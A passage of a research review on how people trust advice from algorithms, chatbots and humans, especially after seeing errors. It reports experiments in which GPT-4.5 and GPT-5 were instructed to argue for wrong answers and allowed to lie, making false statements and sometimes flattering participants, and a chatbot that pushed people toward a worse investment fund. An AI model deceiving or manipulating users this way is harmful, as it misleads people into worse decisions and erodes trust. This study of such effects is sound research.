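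People who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average. In a later experiment, the size of the adjustment researchers allowed made little difference to people's willingness to use the algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the forecasts but care much less about how much. In another of their experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts did not lose confidence in the algorithm after it erred, and after feedback they were more willing to keep using it.

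People who ask a chatbot for advice can normally change its answer or ignore it. The closest comparison in the follow-up is another group, who saw each of the algorithm's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the algorithm's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for participants who made forecasts without seeing the algorithm's. So people who knew the algorithm was imperfect and were free to ignore it still stayed fairly close to it. The 2015 results are therefore weaker evidence about everyday advice from AI than their fame suggests.

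In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) used a new task to reproduce the benefit of letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Their 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals with an algorithm that was off by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. Participants who could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bicycles were significantly more likely to use it. Showing some participants charts of how the algorithm used the weather and the time of day did not make a significant difference. Of the 68 people who did better than the algorithm, 67 had access to its predictions, which suggests that some of them corrected its mistakes.

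### Do people punish algorithms more than humans?

After getting weaker results in some similar studies, Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline experiment to check the smaller one, and the result held up. *Replication report resources*, another teaching text, lists a single published replication by other researchers, Jung and Seiter (2021), who found an effect of about the same size. So the evidence that people become less willing to bet on an algorithm after seeing it perform is fairly good. Researchers agree less about whether people would treat a human adviser any better.

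Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), tested this over ten rounds of advice. Participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's water level, losing money for every centimetre of error. The researchers used the judge-adviser design, told some people the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and revealed the true level after each round. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, which cost anyone who followed it 30% of their starting money, and good in the other nine.

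After the bad advice, people did not turn against the algorithm more than against the expert. Over the following rounds, their use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the expert's. Across the experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.

The null result is weak evidence by itself, because the study had 87 usable participants and Leffrang and colleagues had planned for about 100 to detect a medium-sized effect. The design also made it reasonable to forgive the error. Participants could see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had evidence from the start that the first forecast was unusual. The adviser resembled the steady one in the earlier calculations, whose single mistake should lower expectations only slightly.

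*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, reports the opposite result. OwnYourAI's summary of the paper describes two experiments in which people estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates, then made a noticeable error and, in most versions, apologised. The weight people gave the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. The fall was larger for the weight estimates, which have a correct answer, than for the attractiveness scores.

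If those figures are right, most of the loss had nothing to do with the adviser being a machine, because the human expert lost three-quarters as much influence as the AI did. The experiments also found no difference in how far people's stated confidence in the two advisers fell, even though the AI lost more influence. The order of events may explain why this study found a penalty for machines and the flood study did not. In this study the error came after a run of good advice, whereas in the flood study it came first and was followed by nine rounds of good advice.

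Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite earlier research in which people went on preferring an expert system after seeing it err. A study by Antoniou is less relevant. It asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, telling them that the answers came either from economists or from chatbots, and found that they did not favour the economists. This result bears on dislike of algorithms in general, because participants did not have to decide whether to go on using a source after learning that it had been wrong.

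In *Toward Quantifying Trust Dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave 75 people a memory test with an automated aid and asked them to rate their trust in the aid after each of 40 questions. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did. Trust also fell more after a failure when the person's final answer was wrong than when it was right.

When an adviser is mostly right, a reasonable person's trust changes more after a failure than after a success, because the failure carries more information. With the steady adviser, one right answer raises the accuracy she expects by about half a percentage point, while one wrong answer lowers it by about 4.3 points. To show that people overreact to failures, an experimenter therefore has to compare their change in trust with the change that the evidence justified. The effect of the final outcome is harder to justify, because the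 aid's advice was equally wrong whether or not the person followed it.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

People are especially put off by a machine that fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006). Participants searched for targets on a screen with the help of an automated aid. For some participants the aid missed targets that were easy to see, and for others it missed targets that were hard to see. Those who had seen it miss easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the hard ones. They performed worse overall as a result, because they most needed help with the hard targets.

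Their inference would be sound if a machine that fails at easy tasks always did worse at hard ones. That is roughly true of people. A student who can't add fractions probably can't solve differential equations. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked whether people wrongly apply the same rule to AI, a habit they call human projection. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success on a question was unrelated to how hard people found it.

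A separate group of 911 people predicted ChatGPT's performance and were paid for accuracy. They first estimated how likely it was to answer one question correctly, then saw whether it had got a different question right and could revise their estimate. Their predictions fell more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one, and rose more after it got a hard question right than after it got an easy one right. Their initial predictions were also lower for questions that people find harder, but the decline was about half as steep as when another 222 participants predicted how a human would do. People therefore made some allowance for the difference between AI and humans, but how hard the questions were for humans should not have affected their predictions for this chatbot on these questions at all.

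The same habit affected parents using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dreyfuss and Raux showed current and expecting parents real questions to which Dewey had given useless answers. They paired answers that other parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. For instance, if someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, neither advice on where to install one nor a discussion of baby food helps, but a human might plausibly have mistaken the question for one about installation. The less reasonable answers lowered parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the others did.

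Among parents who had seen the unreasonable errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other parents. Only 1.3% went on to use the chatbot, compared with 3.3%, or about 6 people out of 454 and 15 out of 451. Those numbers are too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect, but the difference in link choices is in the same direction. Dreyfuss and Raux regard the parents' reaction as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. A parent who had seen only a few failures couldn't know that, and an answer about baby food might reasonably have suggested that the system was broken. The parents' mistake was to assume that the strangeness of an error indicates how often an AI fails, as it might with a person.

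Human projection can also keep people relying on an AI after they have seen it fail. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux used easy questions, which people answered correctly 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and hard questions, which people answered correctly 23% of the time and the AI again 66%. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a human or the AI, and saw whether the one they chose answered correctly. They then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. The best plan was to give the easy questions to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI would produce an expected 13.2, and giving everything to humans 10.1.

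Someone who sees the AI beat people on hard questions, and assumes that questions hard for people are also hard for the AI, will conclude that it is better on easy ones too. When the researchers gave the AI a name and made its answers appear as if they were being typed, 34% of participants gave it every question. When they presented it as an impersonal black box, 15% did. The participants who gave it every question had just had 30 chances to see how the AI or a human did on easy questions, of which the AI got about one in three wrong and people about one in five.

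## Why do other experiments find that people prefer algorithmic advice?

Most experiments that find a preference for algorithmic advice measure it before participants have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues named this preference "algorithm appreciation" in 2019, after six experiments on how people use advice from algorithms and from other people.

### The same advice under two labels

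In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and then revised their guess. The estimate was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. Taking an average is a simple algorithm, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the advice came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. The algorithm label raised the weight of advice from 0.30 to 0.45. It also made people more confident in their final answers. Confidence rose by about nine points out of 100 after advice from "an algorithm", and by about half as much after the same advice from people.

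The effect also appeared with questions that seem less suited to calculation. In one experiment, participants forecast the positions of ten songs in the next *Billboard* chart. In another, they read about a stranger and predicted how attractive and funny that stranger would find a person in a photograph. The table adds two more comparisons from the same paper.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Human source they were told about | Weight on the "algorithm" | Weight on the human source |
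|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' chart positions | 215 | 275 people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| A stranger's romantic interest | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, in a new sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A person's age | 671 | One of 314 people | 0.34 | 0.24 |

In the last two rows, the human advice came from a single stranger, so it was reasonable to expect more from the algorithm. That can't explain the first three rows, where the human advice was an average of many guesses. Participants in those experiments knew almost nothing about the algorithm and still gave it more weight than the average.

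People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on both less than they should. In the age experiment, the researchers said that the algorithm had used the estimates of 314 people. If everyone's guess is about equally good and their errors are independent, a person should give her own guess and every other guess equal weight. That means a weight of 1/2 on one other person's guess and 314/315, or nearly 1, on an average of 314 guesses. Participants put 0.24 on the single guess and 0.34 on the algorithm, so they underused both, and they underused the algorithm by more.

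People may prefer algorithmic advice partly because of what they imagine an algorithm to be. When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define the word, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. In the first experiment, people who were better with numbers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice but not to the human advice. Someone who pictures a calculator has good reason to expect consistent answers, and may not trust a chatbot that invents court cases as much.

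Researchers in the field did not expect this result. Logg and colleagues described the matchmaking experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement and decision-making, and offered them a better chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, they predicted that participants would give people's advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Participants actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by nearly as much. Senior researchers predicted no better than graduate students. Logg and colleagues note that other authors often cite the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, although those experiments examined how people respond after seeing an algorithm err.

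Nobody in the experiments by Logg and colleagues learned how accurate the advice was before deciding how far to follow it. Some of the advice was poor, such as a forecast in a later experiment that gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. One did so on 29 December, long after participants had decided how far to follow the advice, so the error could not have affected their decisions.

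### Hard questions and bad advice

The three crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues tested whether the preference depends on how hard the question is. In the first, the advice was always the correct count. On easy photographs, people gave the advice 0.11 more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was presented as the average guess of 5,000 people. On hard photographs, the gap was about 0.14. In the second experiment, each participant received advice from both sources, and people clearly favored the algorithm only on the hard photographs.

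In all three experiments, difficulty raised the weight people gave to an algorithm's advice by just under 0.04 more than it raised the weight they gave to the crowd's. That difference is small compared with the overall effect of difficulty. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. So difficulty mostly makes people take more advice from any source, as they should when they are less sure of their own answers.

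People who received algorithmic advice in the first experiment also spent slightly less time on the questions and felt more confident in their initial guesses. Neither difference appeared on the first question, before they had received any advice. They may have started putting in less effort because they knew an algorithm would advise them, which would also make its mistakes harder to notice.

The third experiment added bad advice, which was double the true number, for half of the photographs. People gave bad advice less weight than good advice from the same source, by 0.11 for the crowd and about 0.145 for the algorithm. They penalised the algorithm more, in line with the 2015 experiments, but still gave its bad advice slightly more weight than the crowd's. The paper's regression estimates suggest that the penalty applied mostly to easy photographs. On hard ones, people seem to have given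 doubled figures about as much weight as correct figures, presumably because they couldn't tell them apart.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, tested what people do when they have a reason to doubt an AI's advice. Their interactive task needed no specialist knowledge and had real payoffs. They found that merely knowing the advice came from an AI caused people to rely on it too much. Participants followed it even when it contradicted the information available to them and their own assessment. This often left them worse off, and sometimes harmed third parties too.

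Following an AI against one's own assessment isn't always a mistake, but the costs in this experiment suggest that many participants did so when the evidence did not justify it. This still differs from deferring to an AI after seeing it make a mistake, because the participants ignored a warning sign about the advice in front of them but did not already know that the adviser had been wrong.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) offered people two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. Participants could in principle identify the better fund by comparing the two, without predicting the market. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's own, with a disclosed interest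 in the choice, did not reduce its influence.

Human advisers with a financial incentive moved people in the same direction, but significantly less. The chatbot may have argued better than the humans, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. But it shows that bad AI advice can have a large effect even when people have the means to see that it is bad.

### Preferring a human but following the AI

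People who say they prefer human advice may still follow an AI's advice about as much as a human's. *Ненавидите нейросети?*, a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), describes three experiments by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 people did investment tasks in which they could win or lose real money. Most first said they would prefer a human financial adviser to an AI. Participants then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount.

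In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed people's investments about as much as the human adviser's did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose the human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how they judge a particular piece of advice.

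Musso and Kappes (2023) had reported an earlier version of the result on a poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*. In their first experiment, 138 people repeated the cycle of investment, advice and revision for 32 rounds, and in the second, 578 people did so for 26 rounds. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (strong preference for a human), the average in the first experiment was 57. The average weight of advice was 0.43 and did not differ between AI and human advisers.

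The preference in that experiment was therefore mild, and a mild preference could easily have little effect on behaviour. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they favoured. People's stated intentions for using the advice also predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did. So attitudes towards AI can matter, but asking people which adviser they prefer is a poor way to predict how much each one will influence them.

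The experiments measured how much the recommendations influenced participants, but not whether the recommendations were accurate or profitable, so they can't show whether participants relied on the AI too much. They also don't show algorithm appreciation in the strict sense, because participants gave the two advisers equal weight.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people and real incentives. Participants followed investment recommendations more often when they came from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. However, most people chose the human when Merkle let them pick an adviser.

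An AI label can increase influence partly because people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better, with a partner who took the opposite side. A language model wrote all of the partner's replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

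In pilot studies, people said that an AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed or that it couldn't hold an opinion. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with it, so they gave less thought to the case for their own side. If that is right, an AI can persuade someone who doesn't think highly of it.

### Which differences in design matter

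The 2015 experiments and those by Logg and colleagues differ in several ways besides whether participants saw errors, including what people compared the algorithm with. To test the effect of this difference, Logg and colleagues gave the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments to 403 new participants, none of whom saw how accurate anyone had been. Among those who chose between an algorithm and another participant, 88% based their bonus on the algorithm, compared with 66% of those who chose between an algorithm and their own estimate.

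Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated their own forecasts above a stranger's. The 22-point difference therefore seems to reflect how highly people think of themselves. But that self-regard isn't enough to turn appreciation of algorithms into aversion, since two-thirds of people still preferred the algorithm's forecasts to their own.

People's preference also depends on who the human adviser is. Logg and colleagues mostly compared algorithms with ordinary people, because it is unclear how much weight an expert's advice deserves. They cite an earlier study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans responded better to stock-market forecasts from human analysts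 than to those from AI.

A personal tie can matter as well. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) covers research showing that people are much more willing to take financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI. Expert advisers account for some findings of aversion, but people don't always favour the expert. Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT more than a financial professional.

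Many experiments on aversion ask people to choose an adviser, while most on appreciation measure how far people move towards advice they have already received. The investment experiments suggest that this difference matters a good deal, because people favoured humans when choosing an adviser but not when responding to advice. People can choose an adviser for reasons unrelated to accuracy. MIT Sloan reports that people who are ashamed of a problem, such as frivolous credit card debt, are more likely to choose an AI adviser even when they consider a human more competent, because they don't expect the AI to judge them.

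Similar motives can work in a human's favour. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice at a German savings bank, found that human involvement in an AI service made its advice more appealing, largely because people responded emotionally to the human presence.

People don't always prefer humans when they have to choose, though. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and from another participant, 39 chose the algorithm. People seem to choose the human mainly when that person is a professional or offers something the machine doesn't.

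A meta-analysis suggests a different explanation. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises its findings: people strongly prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to act on it, but consider AI advice equally good when they only evaluate it as bystanders. They are also more open to AI advice when little is at stake or the matter feels remote. In one of the article's examples, people rate health plans from an AI as highly as those from a human but are less likely to adopt them, because they trust a human more and expect more empathy from one.

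This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the investment experiments, where people acted on the advice with their own winnings at stake and followed the AI at least as much as the human. The need to act therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in results on its own. Empathy may matter more for a health plan than for an investment, in which case an average over many kinds of decision would be a poor guide to any one of them.

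In the table of results, the algorithm's advantage was 0.12 for romantic interest, compared with 0.15 for weight and 0.16 for songs. This gives little support to the idea, which researchers have often assumed, that people accept algorithms for factual questions and reject them for personal ones. But the participants who judged romantic interest were predicting a stranger's taste. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on friends than on a recommender system when the question was their own taste in books, films and jokes. A friend knows things about a person that a system may not, so this preference may have little to do with algorithms as such. Tomaino's results also count against the assumption, because an AI label made people easier to persuade on a matter of opinion.

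Expertise makes a clearer difference, but it affects how people use human advice too. Logg and colleagues asked 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals to make the same weight estimate and three forecasts about world events and business. The public relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people, whereas the professionals relied little on either. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the public's were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, because the professionals had largely ignored it.

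The professionals' behaviour may help explain why doctors and pilots resist algorithmic advice, but it can't explain the results of the 2015 experiments, because their participants had no professional judgement to defend.

Of these features, whether people have seen the algorithm's errors best explains why the two literatures disagree. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were about evenly split, which is broadly what Logg and colleagues found. The preference turned against the algorithm among people who had watched it perform. The researchers randomly assigned who watched, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the change. Merkle similarly found that ChatGPT's advantage weakened once participants saw how its recommendations had turned out.

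However, seeing an algorithm make a mistake doesn't always remove its advantage over human advisers. In the flood-defence experiment by Leffrang and colleagues, the algorithm's advice had more influence overall than the human expert's, despite a bad first forecast. Evidently, an algorithm can keep its advantage if it performs well after the mistake.

An algorithm can also lose more influence than a person after the same mistake and still end up with as much. In the weight-of-advice experiments by Logg and colleagues, people initially gave the algorithm's advice 0.10 to 0.16 more weight than a person's. In the experiments on apologies described earlier, an error reduced the weight given to the AI's advice by 0.11 more than it did for the human expert's. If both figures held for the same task, the AI would finish about level with the human or slightly ahead. Experimenters would therefore find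 aversion if they measured only the drop in weight, but not if they measured only the final weight.

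## Do people stop following a language model that keeps being wrong?

People follow a language model less once they learn that it keeps being wrong, but many still follow it when they are unsure of their own answers. If nobody tells them about the errors, a model that has always been wrong can persuade them as often as one that has always been right. The most direct evidence comes from the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a chatbot adviser could argue for its answers. In most earlier experiments, the adviser gave only a number or a recommendation.

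### Five conversations with a chatbot

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half the questions were about physics and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. In one, someone takes a rock out of a canoe floating in a swimming pool and puts it in the water, and participants had to decide whether the pool's water level goes up or down (it goes down). In another, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and they had to decide whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. People got about half the questions wrong, which is no better than guessing.

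Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the advisor might not always be correct. After each conversation, participants answered the question again. Conversations could last up to five minutes but averaged just over one.

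The chatbot established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. The table shows the results for all four experiments, with the share of people who would have switched by chance given how unsure they were.

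| Experiment | Final question | Correct answers shown? | Chatbot always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| 2 | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% | 38% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% | 3% |
| 3 | One they were sure of and had right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% | 3% |
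| 4 | One they were sure of, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested | 5% |

### After four revealed errors

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The chatbot persuaded 95% of people after four right answers and 61% after four wrong ones, which was still most of the group and significantly more than chance. The 61% represents about 22 of 36 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

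The errors reduced the chatbot's influence at first. Among people whose chatbot was always wrong, the share it won over when it disagreed with them fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. It then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because the question changed. Participants had felt very sure of their answers to the questions in the first four conversations, with an average confidence of 91%, but had little idea about the one in the fifth, with an average confidence of 21%. People still listened to the chatbot on a question they were unsure about, even after learning to reject it on questions they thought they could answer.

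This was less foolish than it sounds. Participants had got two of the first four questions wrong despite feeling sure of their answers, so the feedback gave them reason to doubt themselves as well as the chatbot. The always-wrong chatbot had agreed with them on those two questions, which may have made its errors look like mistakes anybody could make. Participants were also about as sure of their final answer as the person in the earlier calculations who was 60% confident. That person should keep following a steady adviser after four errors, but do the opposite of what a possibly broken one recommends.

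Following the chatbot also didn't reduce people's accuracy much, because the researchers made its final answer right for about half of the participants, regardless of its record. Across all three groups, 51% had the right answer before the last conversation and 47% had it afterwards. The participants couldn't have known that the chatbot's record had no bearing on its final answer, so this doesn't excuse their choice, but it means the 61% measures influence rather than harm.

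In this experiment, a chatbot with a good record posed the greater danger. When a chatbot that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, 23 of 24 people switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

### When nobody reveals the errors

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never saw the correct answers. The chatbot persuaded about nine in ten of them on the final question, whatever its record, and its influence didn't change noticeably over the five conversations.

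Nobody had told the participants about the always-wrong chatbot's errors. As far as they knew, an adviser had given them four arguments, two of which supported what they already thought. The 89% for that chatbot therefore isn't evidence that they forgave its errors.

Participants had some sense of when the chatbot was wrong. When it disagreed with them in the first conversation, it persuaded 88% of people if it argued for the right answer and 54% if it argued for the wrong one. At the end, they also said the always-right chatbot had made fewer incorrect statements than the other two. Yet people who had resisted false claims early on were just as easy to persuade in the last conversation.

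Jones and colleagues find this worrying, because it suggests that people can reject a false claim without becoming more sceptical of its source. On these questions, though, people had good reason not to become more sceptical. Nearly half of the answers they felt surest about were wrong, so disagreeing with the chatbot was poor evidence that it had made a mistake. Someone who trusted it less after every disagreement would have been making the error in Elga's horse-racing example.

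The design also removed a common clue to an adviser's quality, which is how often the adviser agrees with you. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people can learn how good a human adviser is without feedback, because they come to trust advisers who confidently agree with them. This works as long as people are usually right themselves. Here each participant was right on exactly half of the first four questions, and the chatbot agreed with them on exactly half, so they couldn't use agreement to judge its accuracy. A bad adviser also can't give a wildly wrong answer when a question has only two options. People may therefore be better at judging a chatbot on everyday questions, where they know more and wrong answers can be more obviously absurd.

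People often kept asking an AI for advice that was almost always wrong, even with money at stake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice would almost always be wrong. Two of the experiments varied the stakes and let people choose whether to ask the AI. With no money at stake, people consulted it on an average of about 5.4 of the six questions in one experiment and 5.3 in the other. When they earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, the averages were about 4.9 and 4.5.

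In the second of those experiments, people who had money at stake and could ask the AI got 16% of the questions right and declined to answer 8%. People with money at stake but no AI got 27% right and declined 41%. Under the payment rule, these results work out to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions with the AI and 3 cents without it.

Participants did not find out the correct answers as they went. Even so, people with money at stake asked the AI less often, which suggests they had some doubts about it.

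### When people are sure of their answers

Jones and colleagues ran their first two experiments at different times, so the difference in results might have come from having different participants. In the third, they randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not. They also made it much harder for the chatbot to change participants' minds on the final question, which was now the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). On that question, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

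When participants saw the correct answers, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 21% of them, which is not significantly above the 3% expected by chance (p = 0.067). But each group had only about 50 people, and if the effect is real, 21% is a lot of people to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The 21% is consistent with the 61% in the first experiment because, although the chatbot's record was equally bad in both, participants in the third experiment knew far more about the final question.

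Seeing the correct answers made people less willing to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong, but more willing to follow one that had always been right, even though it was now wrong for the first time. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of people and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could easily be chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%.

About half of the participants saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" instead of having a conversation. The line named one answer as correct but gave no argument for it. These hints persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for conversations. When participants saw the correct answers, hints from an always-right assistant persuaded 25% and hints from an always-wrong one persuaded 6%.

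The hints are the better test of deference because they came without arguments, so the people who followed them can't have been persuaded by one. The results therefore show that people almost entirely stopped deferring to an AI on questions they were sure of after four revealed errors. Much of the influence the chatbot kept in conversation was probably persuasion. The researchers didn't test hints on questions people were unsure of, so we don't know how much of the 61% in the first experiment was deference.

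The researchers used a language model to label 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. Chatbots made false statements in 94% of conversations when they argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% when they argued for a right one. Chatbots whose first message complimented the participant's intelligence were more likely to persuade them, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. In the first three experiments, people who had studied the subject were no harder to persuade than others, while people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

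The chatbot sometimes conceded, including in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue that the sourdough jar was half full on day 5. Concessions were most common in the third experiment, mainly in the last conversation, so a chatbot that conceded less often might have persuaded more people there.

### Human advisers and chatbots with the same record

The fourth experiment compared a chatbot, this time OpenAI's GPT-5, with human advisers. The researchers recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisers, with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The 263 people who received the advice always saw the correct answers afterwards. Before the final question, advisers had been right either every time or half the time.

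A better record helped the chatbot much more than it helped human advisers. The chatbot persuaded 55% of people after being wrong half the time and 90% after being right every time, while the humans persuaded 45% and 51%. Being wrong half the time also reduced the chatbot's influence more. It persuaded people in 74% of disagreements in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while human advisers with the same record went from 50% to 45%. Even so, a chatbot that had been wrong half the time persuaded slightly more people than a human who had been right every time.

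This doesn't show that people forgive humans more readily than machines. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those who had a human adviser thought it was an AI. The human advisers also argued badly, and their messages were typically about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the chatbot. An adviser who keeps reaching the right answer for bad reasons may not get much credit. To separate the effect of an adviser's track record from that of the quality of its arguments, a study would need to present the same words labelled as human or AI, as the studies of algorithm appreciation did.

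Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". In the fourth experiment, the chatbot won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record. After a perfect record, it won 90%, which was not a significant increase. It was also highly persuasive from the start in the first two experiments.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. In most of those first conversations the chatbot argued for the right answer, which is easier than arguing for a wrong one, whereas in the last conversation it was right only half the time. When the last conversation was compared with first conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfect record raised its success rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). The increase was less clear on a broader comparison (p = 0.098).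 In the third experiment, the always-right chatbot persuaded 67% of people who could see its record and 38% of those who couldn't. So people give a chatbot credit for being right, at least on questions where they would otherwise have trusted themselves.

### Telling error from deceit

The people who kept following the always-wrong chatbot in the first experiment had noticed that it was often wrong. When asked how often it had said incorrect things, they gave an average rating of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right chatbot.

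They were less sure why it had been wrong. They rated the likelihood that it had made errors or had bad information at 5.7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer at 5.9. The other groups also rated the two explanations similarly. The second explanation was true, since the model could have answered correctly if the researchers had let it. Jones and colleagues infer that people may mistake an AI that is working against them for one that is merely unreliable.

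A suspicion rating of 5.9 out of 7 is high, but it may be inflated, because participants only saw the question after the last conversation and its wording might have suggested deceit to them. If they had already suspected deceit, their willingness to listen would be harder to defend than if they had suspected error, because an adviser that means to mislead can give right answers when doing so helps it mislead.

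Other studies of self-reported trust also find mixed reactions to errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about answers that language models had made up, 49% of participants said that encountering such answers had not changed their trust. Another 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Some people in the last group had not known that models invent things until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who spotted a flaw in a model's reasoning reported much lower trust than people who missed it. Neither result shows whether people went on to follow the models less.

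### How far the four experiments reach

The chatbots in these experiments were instructed to persuade people of a particular answer, and in the last conversation they always disagreed with the participant. An ordinary assistant that errs by accident may argue less hard for its mistakes, and it will often make them on questions where people have no prior view.

The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used a broader sample, but everyone in it saw the correct answers, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students. No participants earned money for being right. They had only five short conversations in one sitting, whereas regular users may have hundreds over several months. Each experiment used a single model, and GPT-4.5, the model in the first three, is no longer available.

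Lack of payment is probably not the main reason people kept following bad advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first of three experiments was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

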